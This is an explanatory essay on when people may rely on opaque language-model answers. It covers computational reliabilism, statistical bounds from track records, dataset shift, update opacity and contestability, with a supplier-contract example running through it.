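# Accepting, checking or repairing the answers of an AI system whose reasoning cannot be followed

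## What it means to accept an answer one cannot check

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and people now ask such programs questions they would once have asked a lawyer, an analyst or a mathematician. Often nobody can follow every step the program took from the question to the answer, a condition philosophers and computer scientists call opacity. Someone who receives an opaque answer can accept it because the system has usually been right, test the answer itself, correct it before use, or examine the process that produced it. Which of these is reasonable, and when, is disputed, and philosophers debated much of this about computer simulations before language models existed.

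A manager at a small company gives a model a long supplier contract and asks whether the company can end it early. The model's answer is yes. The manager is not a lawyer, has not read the whole contract, and wants to send notice this week.

### How the answer comes about

Software first splits the contract and the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by large tables of other numbers, called weights, combines the results, and repeats the operation through many layers. The final result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Many models generate written working, called a chain of thought, in the same way before the answer.

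An automatic procedure, not a person, sets a model's weights. Developers start with random values and run enormous amounts of text through the network, and the procedure nudges each weight in whatever direction makes the actual next token a little more probable. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or other programs score highly. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the resulting strategies lie in the billions of computations behind every word and are inscrutable to the company that built the model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, puts the leading models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, which are mostly weights.

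The weights are not reasons, and their number alone does not explain why. A law library is also too big for one reader, but the reader can open any volume and find a sentence that supports a claim or undercuts it. A weight is a number such as 0.02, and it enters the calculation whether the text is a contract or a recipe. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that inside the model there is "just a bunch of numbers". No single weight represents the termination clause. Any information the network holds about that clause is a pattern across a great many numbers, each of which also belongs to other patterns. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this difficulty "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) attributes part of it to this spreading of information across many numbers, a form of representation that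 scientists are not used to.

### Opacity and where it comes from

Most of the later literature starts from the definition of epistemic opacity in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

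Opacity in this sense varies between people and over time. A process that is opaque to the manager today may not be opaque to an engineer, or to the same manager next year. One unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, so a pocket calculator is opaque to most of its users. Humphreys thought that most simulations have the more serious kind, essential opacity, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

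Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argued that the definition has difficulty with what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the solution of the model's equations for one moment in time, they seem relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to know their results. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. One solution, which Beisbart credits to the philosophers Durán and Formanek, is to call a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

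Beisbart was writing about simulations, but his version suits language models better than the hand-check does. In a simulation the equations are the justification, so a person who could verify every step would know that the result follows from them. A person who verified every multiplication behind the language model's "yes" would know that the computer had run the model properly, but would know nothing more about whether the company can leave the contract.

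Opacity also has several sources, and they call for different remedies. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take a list of three from the researcher Jenna Burrell:

- A company or a state may keep the workings secret. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. Disclosure would cure this.
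- The reader may lack the technical skill. Training cures that, or a hired specialist.
- The system may be too large and complex for any human reader, and then neither disclosure nor training is enough.

The manager probably faces all three at once. The vendor keeps the weights private, the manager could not interpret them, and neither could anyone else. Some companies publish the full weights of their models, but even specialists who can inspect every number cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone could finish a full review of the old version. They also think that some of the opacity holds in principle, because training settles part of the program without human oversight, and afterwards possibly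 nobody can tell which parts the designers put in and which came from the data.

### Two senses of "on faith"

When people object that acting on an answer one cannot check means taking it on faith, they conflate two rather different states of mind.

A person who accepts an answer she cannot check may have no evidence for it, or she may have evidence about its source but none about the reasons behind it. The manager has no evidence if she picked the model because it came up first in a search, does not know how well such systems handle contracts, and believes the answer because it reads well. Most patients have evidence about the source. They could not follow the pharmacology behind a prescription, but they know that the doctor went through medical school, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give this as the ordinary ground for relying on a physician's competence.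 Much of what people believe about medicine, law or distant countries rests on the same kind of evidence, and it would be odd to call all of it blind faith.

The evidence about an AI system as a source is mainly its track record, meaning how often its past answers to known kinds of question were found to be right. Computational reliabilism is the view that such reliability can justify belief in the output whether or not anyone can follow the process. Schliesser (2026) points out in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other, and partly to themselves.

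*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that the humanlike form of a chatbot's language encourages users to rely on the text instead of verifying the facts. This habit is reasonable with a human adviser, because most people who write fluent legal prose have had some legal training. Fluency is much weaker evidence of competence in a language model. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes outputs that are often indistinguishable from human judgments, although the mechanism that produces them is not a form of judgment. A manager who judges an answer by its tone has no evidence about its source, though she can easily feel that she does.

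Even if the manager has good evidence that the system is reliable, she still has to decide how much weight to give its answer against what she already knows. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that some AI systems qualify as authorities because of their demonstrated reliability. It contrasts AI Preemptionism, the view that the system's output replaces the user's own reasons, with the view Lange defends, that the output is one reason among others. Suppose the manager dimly remembers that the supplier gave a discount in return for a fixed term. She would disregard that memory under preemption, but on Lange's view she would weigh it along with the output. That seems right, if only because the model never had that evidence.

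### Reliance and trust

The comparison with a doctor brings in an expectation that does not apply to software. Patients rely on a doctor to be right, but they also expect her to act in their interest and feel betrayed if she does not. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers have variously identified as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A driver only relies on a car, and so feels disappointed rather than betrayed when it fails to start.

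People can rely on each other without trust too. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on the tax return but none to trust the adviser. Pritchard holds that personal trust in an informant requires at least that the informant believes what he presents as true, and that current generative AI is not the kind of thing that could meet this condition. He acknowledges some disagreement about whether such systems understand their own output.

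We may not have to settle this for the contract. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes its standards from the philosophy of testimony without ascribing beliefs or intentions to the model. It requires competence and output that fits the situation of the people who depend on it, which means, among other things, that they can evaluate it in context. By that standard, a "yes" with a pointer to the relevant clause is better than a "yes" alone.

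Pritchard also argues against reliance itself. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is statistically reliable, but it is unsafe if a design flaw means that it nearly fails on every jump, because it could easily have failed on the jumps that went well. He argues that knowledge needs safety in this sense, and that the answers of generative AI are reliable but unsafe, since these systems also produce made-up facts and sources. A belief that rests only on the model's output is therefore not knowledge, even if it is true.

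Pritchard's evidence of fragility is general. It does not establish how easily a particular model would go wrong about termination clauses, and a model might be much sturdier on some kinds of question than on others. But part of his argument still holds. A sturdy parachute and a fragile one can have the same record of openings. A rigger who takes both apart can tell which is which, but someone who has only the record cannot, at least until the conditions change. Because a language model is opaque, its users are in the same position as the person who has only the record. Pritchard's advice is fairly mild, which is that people can gain knowledge with generative AI as long as they scrutinise its output and have independent support for it.

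### Checking an answer and checking the reasoning

A person may be able to independently check an answer, the reasoning behind it, or both. If a model outputs that 8051 equals 83 times 97, one multiplication confirms this, however the model found the factors. With a forecast, it may be possible to check only the reasoning. Suppose an engineer estimates that a dam has a small chance of failing in the next hundred years, and a colleague goes through the calculation and finds no errors. Nobody can check the estimate itself as they could the multiplication, because a dam still standing a century later would be consistent with either a small risk or a fairly large one.

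A language model's "reasoning" can mean the chain of thought it writes out for anyone to read or the unreadable computation inside the network. If the written argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true no matter what produced the text, so the argument can support the answer. But its validity does not show that it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually led the model to the answer.

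Schliesser discusses remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI systems that arrive at a proof as if by helicopter. Mathematicians can examine the proof, but they miss what they would have learned by working their way to it, which is how the surrounding mathematics fits together. Schliesser also warns that checking at the research frontier requires somebody very skilled, and that it becomes harder and more expensive as AI systems solve the easier problems.

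Checking an answer and checking the reasons behind it also yield different information. *Brokerage in the Black Box* mentions image classifiers that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. If such a classifier labels a real wolf in snow, its answer passes any check of the answer alone. Only someone who examined the reasons would discover the reliance on snow and could expect the 
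classifier to mislabel the next husky in snow. A successful check of one answer shows that the answer is correct, but by itself it provides little evidence about later answers.

### Four ways to treat the contract answer

Suppose the main text of the contract lets either side leave on written notice, but an annex near the end withdraws this right unless the supplier has broken its obligations, which it has not. The model's "yes" is wrong, and nobody at the company knows it yet.

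Accepting the answer means sending the notice because the model has been right about earlier contracts. The manager then learns about the annex from the supplier's lawyer. If there had been no annex, the same decision would have been correct and cost her almost nothing.

An output check tests the answer without regard to how the model found it. The manager, or preferably a lawyer who has not seen the answer, reads the termination provisions through to the last annex, then compares their own conclusion with the model's. This catches the mistake but takes up much of the time the model was meant to save. And while a lawyer can establish what the clauses say, they can only predict how a court would read a badly drafted one.

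Output repair changes, replaces or blocks the answer after the model has produced it. The company might run a second program that looks for restrictions on termination and changes "yes" to "only if the supplier is in breach". The manager then gets the right answer, but the model is unchanged, so a colleague who uses it without the second program will still get "yes". Changing the model's weights or training would be model repair. Output repair can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

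An audit examines how the model produced its answer. An auditor could check whether the chain of thought mentions the annex, or look for signs that training had favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones. The auditor could also delete the notice clause from the contract and ask the question again. If the answer is still "yes", it probably did not depend on that clause. This could happen even with a contract that has no annex, where "yes" is correct. The manager could then safely send her notice, but would have good reason to be wary of the model's answer about the next contract.

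## The case for relying on a track record

If the manager accepts the model's answer about her contract as it stands, she saves the time a check would take. The best-developed defence of doing so is computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán and several co-authors worked out for computer simulations and later extended to machine learning. It requires more evidence than a record of correct answers.

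### The argument for computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, start from a sceptical worry about opacity. If people may believe a result only after surveying every step that led to it, then they may not believe the results of most simulations. Durán and Formanek reply by dropping the requirement to survey the steps. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People cannot survey all the steps of a large computation.
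2. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
3. A computation can be a reliable process.
4. People can find out whether it is reliable without surveying its steps.
5. So people can have justified beliefs in the results of a computation they cannot follow.

The idea that reliability justifies belief comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. Anyone who thinks a person must be able to follow the reasons for an answer will reject the argument at this point.

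Goldman required only that the process that produces a belief be reliable, whether or not the believer has any idea that it is. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, since it cannot explain why researchers work so hard to test their programs. They think a researcher can rely on a computation without following it, but only if she can give reasons for thinking her tests of it are reliable. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

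Durán and Jongsma applied the argument to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that more transparency is not always necessary, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes them as saying that it is not sufficient either. This seems right, though incomplete. A doctor who learns which patch of skin led a program to output "melanoma" still does not know how often the program is right about melanomas.

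### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the equations behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one model.
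- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Techniques that work tend to survive, and programmers drop the ones that fail.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) expands the list to three types of "reliability indicator". The first covers technical performance, such as error rates and behaviour on unfamiliar data. The second covers scientific practice, especially whether the program's concepts fit established theory. The third is social and includes whether other researchers can replicate the results and come to accept them after debate. Durán applies the indicators to Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector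 could have found all of these faults before the first overdose, when the treatment record was still clean.

A track record is only part of what a computational reliabilist wants. When Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", he means that it is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. The record is evidence of that propensity, just as ten heads in a row are weak evidence that a coin is biased.

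Durán's main example of a good record that justifies nothing is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network had a 0.954 chance of rating a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, though the two measures can differ. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently not just memorised the photos. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because the network contained no concept of criminality beyond facial measurements and no theory of crime supported it.

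If the network had been right about 95% of all faces, old and new, it is hard to see how a reliabilist could refuse to believe its outputs merely for lack of a theory. The more charitable reading is that the missing theory is a reason to doubt that the network would be as accurate on new faces. Durán does doubt that the accuracy would survive a larger and more diverse set of photos. On this reading, the other indicators matter because they help predict how the system will do on cases outside its record.

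Most of these indicators provide little evidence about a language model that answers legal questions. Verification needs a specification, and nobody has written down equations that define the correct reading of a contract. The manager could put her question to several models, but models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes. That leaves mostly validation, which here means comparing past answers with what lawyers or courts concluded. A reliabilist defense of the manager therefore has to rely heavily on the model's track record.

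### The comparison with medicine

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) that medicine already accepts treatments because of their track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. They are justified by evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who insists on an explanation may choose a worse treatment because the theory behind it sounds plausible. London thinks hospitals could make the same mistake by insisting on explainable AI at the expense of accuracy.

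Hatherley (2025) replies in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that choosing an interpretable system may not mean losing accuracy. Researchers dispute whether opaque systems are generally more accurate, and in many cases interpretable ones seem to do equally well. He also points out that patients depend on how well the doctor and the system perform together. A slightly less accurate system that the doctor understands could lead to better treatment, though only measurement can show whether it does.

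London's comparison shows that using something can be justified even when we don't know how it works. But a good drug trial has features that a company's experience with a language model usually lacks. The researchers decide in advance which patients to enrol and measure the outcome for all of them, and next year's tablets will contain the same lithium that was tested in the trial.

### What a clean record can show

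Suppose the company's lawyers have checked the model's answers to 300 earlier contract questions and found no mistakes. How low can the manager conclude the failure rate is?

Call the failure rate p. If the questions were a representative sample and each answer was right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, one rules out every failure rate that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left standing is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

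p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The same method gives a bound when the record contains a mistake:

| Answers scored | 95% upper bound, no mistakes | 95% upper bound, one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

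If a system answers 300 questions without a mistake, that supports the claim that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such answers. It is also hard to tell a good system from an excellent one by a short record. A model that fails once in 1,000 questions will answer 300 without a mistake about 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 will do so about 97% of the time.

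Whether 1% is good enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise computational reliabilism for leaving open how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. As a rough example, suppose a lawyer charges €500 to read the contract and would catch any mistake, while a wrongful notice would cost the company €200,000. Skipping the lawyer then saves money only if fewer than 1 answer in 400 is wrong. To establish that, the manager needs about 1,200 answers without a mistake, so her 300 are not enough, even if the formula's assumptions hold.

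### When the record misleads

The formula assumes that future questions will be like the scored ones. Hatherley describes several ways this assumption fails in hospitals. All are cases of "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The hospital may change its records software, so that the same information arrives in another format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may be diagnosed with a rare condition, leading many more people to come in and ask about it.

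A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), an earlier version of his chapter, Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although others have called IBM's claims inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

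Even a small share of new questions greatly raises the bound on the failure rate. If one in ten of next year's contracts is of a kind not in the record, the bound the manager can claim rises from 1% to about 11%, because the record doesn't rule out the model failing on every contract of that kind.

A change in the mix of cases alone can also make a track record misleading. About 40% of Wu and Zhang's photos came from the criminal group. If the network were right about 95% of the faces in each group, about 93% of the people it flagged as criminal in that collection would belong to the criminal group. In a population where one person in a hundred belongs to that group, the figure would be about 16%, even though the network would be just as accurate on each group as before.

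It is just as easy to overestimate how independent the trials are. Companies reuse contract templates, and a model that reads a clause correctly once will probably read it correctly the next time. If, in the extreme case, the 300 contracts follow 30 templates and the model gets either all or none of the contracts on each template right, the lawyers have run only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. The same correlation affects anyone who has to worry about many users at once, such as an insurer or a regulator. If a thousand companies ask one model about the same standard clause and it misreads the clause, all thousand get the wrong answer, whereas a thousand lawyers would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

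The answers that get scored may also be the ones that are easy to score. If the model wrongly says the manager can leave a contract, she sends a notice and the supplier's lawyer objects. If it wrongly says she can't, she stays in the contract and nobody finds out that she could have left. Her record will therefore contain most of the wrong "yes" answers and almost none of the wrong "no" answers. Suppose the model answered 1,000 questions and the company found no mistakes among the 300 for which it learned the truth. A failure rate of 5% among the other 700 would make the overall rate 3.5%. In some fields the truth is not available at all. Hatherley mentions sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test.

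Drawing the questions at random from the ones people really ask, and scoring every one of them, including the hard cases, would fix most of this. That takes a lot of work, and it shows that a track record consists of output checks somebody has already done. Doboszewski and Elder take a similar view of opaque programs that could help turn radio-telescope data into images of black holes. They think astronomers can establish such a program's reliability without examining its inner workings, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

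### Rare and serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, was a reliabilist, but he raised a problem for the view in a 2020 talk. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports his argument that a single error can be so egregious that we should stop regarding the system as reliable, even though one more error hardly changes its success rate. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious".

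Durán's example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for the horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Measured by how often it had worked, the software had failed once after a long run of successes.

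Durán replies that we need not always give up our assessment of the system, and that what we should do depends on the kind of error. He first separates random errors from systematic ones. If someone runs the program again under similar conditions and the same serious error comes back, it is probably systematic. If it does not come back, it may have been plain bad luck, and the assessment can stand. For systematic errors he looks at what was wrong with the evidence of reliability:

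- It may have held only under certain conditions. A face recognition program that works on bare faces can fail on people in surgical masks. Users should then suspend their reliance until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program.
- It may have been evidence of the wrong kind, as with Wu and Zhang's facial measurements. Once a better indicator is available, users are obliged to revise their view and, where the old indicator fails, adopt the new one.
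- Evidence on some point may have been missing altogether. NarxCare, an American system that looks for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and researchers to debate and cross-check critical cases, and if necessary to overrule the earlier assessment.

He concedes that these conditions probably do not cover every case. They also do not suit language models equally well. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might misread an annex in one run out of five, which is neither a fluke nor an error that recurs every time. More importantly, people can use the conditions to revise their opinion of a system after a serious error is discovered, but the manager has to decide before she sends the notice.

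A reliabilist can decide in advance to count serious errors separately and hold them to a stricter limit. An overall failure rate is the wrong number to look at if a wrong date in a summary is a nuisance but a wrongful termination could ruin the company. The 3/n bound applies in the same way to serious errors alone. But Humphreys' objection is still awkward in practice, because under that bound, showing that ruinous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers means scoring about 30,000 answers and finding no ruinous error, and few companies will ever have that many answers to score.

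Testers can find some of these errors sooner by looking for them. A test at the velocities Ariane 5 would reach should have exposed the fault, and a lawyer could write test contracts that hide the important exception in an annex. Because such tests are harder than the usual questions, their results are a poor measure of the ordinary failure rate. The results belong with the other indicators that Durán wants alongside the record.

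### Weighing the answer against one's own judgement

Hatherley discusses what philosophers call the reconciliation problem. A specialist examines a patient and decides on one treatment, but an opaque system recommends another. She cannot ask it for its reasons as she could a colleague, so it is unclear how far she should change her mind. A reliabilist would advise her to defer to whichever of the two is more reliable. Hatherley objects that often nobody knows which one is. The system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in this town, or for this patient's age group, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another.

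The difficulty remains even when both success rates are known. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. So when they disagree, the system is right about 68% of the time, well below its overall 95%. For an illness on which the doctor is right 99% of the time, the figure drops to about 16%.

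Someone who reads "95% accurate" and defers on that basis is therefore making a mistake, but a reliabilist can correct it by also measuring how often the system is right when it and the user disagree. A hospital could record every case in which doctor and system differed and find out later who was right. This would be slow, because with the figures above they disagree in 14% of cases, so the hospital would need more than 2,000 patients to collect 300 disagreements. These records also would not help much with a one-off piece of knowledge, such as the manager's dim memory of a discount in return for a fixed term, since there is no data on how often the model is right when the user remembers something that the contract does not say.

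Schmidt and Blatt would add that the manager needs more than the model's record. They think the whole process by which a person forms a belief has to be reliable, including how she interprets the output. In their example, a rescue robot displays "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the same display can be part of a reliable process for the engineer and an unreliable one for the novice. This point is compatible with relying on a track record, but it means scoring what users concluded and did as well as what the system displayed. Experiments on users give reason to expect that the two will differ.

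### When the system changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same, but systems often change. Developers retrain their models, frequently to correct for dataset shift, and the new version may answer an old question differently. Hatherley calls the resulting problem "update opacity", meaning that even an expert cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because extra training data can reduce a model's accuracy. Even the order in which the training procedure goes through the data can substantially change the result.

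Human experts also change their minds without notice, but Hatherley argues that people can ask an expert why, that small updates are less likely to change an expert's advice dramatically, and that an expert usually affects far fewer decisions. He also cites research in which updates to a system disrupted users' sense of when to rely on it, so users and system together did worse for a while.

After an update, 300 error-free answers from the old version do not count as 300 trials of the new one. Computer scientists have a measure that helps to some extent, the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right at least 99% of the time and the score is 99%, the new version is right at least 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). Hatherley notes that developers who aim for high compatibility tend to give up some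 of the improvement they wanted from the update.

I think the better answer is to run the test again. The lawyers have already established the right answers to the 300 questions, so the company can put them to the new version in an afternoon, without anyone having to understand what the update did. A clean result supports the same bound as before. The result can mislead if the developer trained the new version on the test questions, or if the company used the same questions to choose among so many versions that the best score is partly luck. Both are reasons to keep the questions private and to replace some of them regularly. The company also has to know when the model has been updated. If the vendor changes it without saying so, the company will have a record of a system it no longer uses.

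A small company can re-run 300 questions but cannot collect and score 30,000. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users will have to rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against public standards and remain open to criticism from other experts. They would require developers to give certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main components, the design choices and the problems the developers foresee. Testers who know nothing about how a system works will find it hard to guess where it is likely to fail, so this requirement brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

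## The case that someone must be able to follow the reasons

Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to know how a system works because that would help them test it. Other writers hold that someone must be able to follow the reasons for an answer even when the tests have gone well, but they differ about what the reasons are for. Reasons can be evidence that an answer is true, they can help people understand why it is true, and a person who loses out because of a decision may have a right to hear them. Only their use as evidence affects whether the manager should believe the model's "yes".

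### Someone to answer for the work

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the way scientists depend on each other. In a large collaboration nobody can check everything. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis may lack the training to find a mistake in it, so she has to trust that he did not fake or botch the work. He can betray that trust, and his colleagues can hold him responsible if he does. Peer review, training and written records give her some grounds for that trust, although they depend on honest reviewers.

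Scientists also use instruments they do not understand. On the usual view, they trust the makers, as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen argues that this does not work for AI systems whose workings nobody can fully know, because no accountable person can vouch for the process. Training settles some questions of values, such as how many healthy patients a program may alarm in order to miss fewer sick ones, and nobody can take informed responsibility for a choice they cannot see. She also describes a small printed patch that looks like a jumble of colours to people but makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that are still not entirely clear.

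She argues that no philosophical account fits both current practice and the need for trust, though she does not ask scientists to give these systems up. One account treats the scientist and the system as a single "extended agent" for which the scientist takes responsibility. Some defenders require the scientist to monitor the system, which its opacity prevents. The philosopher Andy Clark drops this requirement, but that leaves the scientist responsible for something they cannot oversee.

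A reliabilist can reply that the person who tests a system may take responsibility for the testing. A researcher who validates a classifier can report how she chose the sample and how often the classifier was wrong about men and about women, and colleagues can blame her if she made up the figures. Koskinen objects that computational reliabilists never say who is responsible, but on this account the researcher is. However, she can vouch only for what she thought to measure, so if she never compared age groups, nobody has taken responsibility for how often the classifier is wrong about older people.

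Some of this is relevant to whether an instrument's readings are right. A faked test record is not evidence, and an engineer who understands an instrument can predict failures that no test has covered. But if the evidence for two instruments is equally good, having someone to blame for one of them does not make its next reading more likely to be right.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Suppose a hiring program is right about 95% of applicants. A rejected applicant cannot learn from that figure whether she is among the other 5%. Smart and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people implicitly judge machine learning by its reliability, and that this is not enough when using a system requires moral justification. They call for "robust human processes" as a moral "wrapper" around the outputs. They also think the usual complaints about inscrutability may be misplaced,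 so they want people to take responsibility for the decision more than they want anyone to trace the computation.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that to challenge a decision, the rejected applicant needs information she can use to demand that somebody revoke or review it. This information must show a serious possibility of error, but it need not prove one. Experts can justify using a model on everybody partly by its track record, and an applicant can get advice on how to do better next time, such as taking another internship, which the literature calls recourse. Neither helps her challenge the decision already made. The European Union's data protection law already includes a right to contest automated decisions.

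Companies often give people a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A program can find such explanations by varying the inputs, without anyone examining how the model works inside. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whose results on personality tests counted against him for low-skill service jobs. Proving that a better score would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the low score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score might have none.

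Many such statements can be true of one decision, and a company can choose to disclose only the harmless ones. It may tell an applicant that another year of experience would have got him the interview, without telling him that being white would have too. Sometimes only a combination of features changes the result. An applicant might still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but not as a white man. If there are ten features that an employer must not consider, each with a single alternative value, someone has to test 1,023 combinations to check that none would have changed the result. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of their own variations on the model. They concede that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data.

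In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls for models that people can read from the start. A simpler model built to explain an opaque one must differ from it on some inputs, since otherwise people could just use the simpler model instead. A scorecard that adds points for age and previous convictions needs no second model to explain it, and a defendant reading it can see if the clerk has entered four convictions when he has only one.

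Hatherley noted that researchers dispute how much this reduces accuracy, and the effect probably depends on the task. A scorecard suits decisions based on a few facts, but nobody has written one that can read a supplier contract. A readable model can also measure the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention programs that infer a defendant's risk of reoffending from his criminal history, which puts people from heavily policed communities at a disadvantage even when the formula is clear.

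Some critics of a right to explanation reply that it holds algorithms to a standard that companies, public agencies and even scientists do not meet. Others doubt that laypeople know enough statistics to use the explanations. The first objection is fair when people demand to see every step of the reasoning, since nobody can see every step of an official's thinking either. It is weaker when they ask only to be able to contest a decision, because an official can state the grounds for a refusal and a reviewer can test those grounds without knowing what the official was thinking.

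A successful challenge sometimes corrects a false belief, as with the miscounted convictions. But much of this argument is about fairness. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her even if the program's forecast of her performance is accurate.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that even in mathematics a valid chain of reasoning is not enough by itself. They were attacking a plan for proving software correct by formal logic. In their account, a proof begins as a message to colleagues. If the colleagues find it interesting, its author writes it up and referees read it. Other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. The theorem gains credibility through this process.

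Their own examples show that readers are fallible. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group obtained the American result.

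De Millo and his co-authors thought that formal proofs about programs could never go through this process. Such proofs are very long but shallow, so nobody would read them, and people could only believe them blindly or not at all. They also predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never pass a real program.

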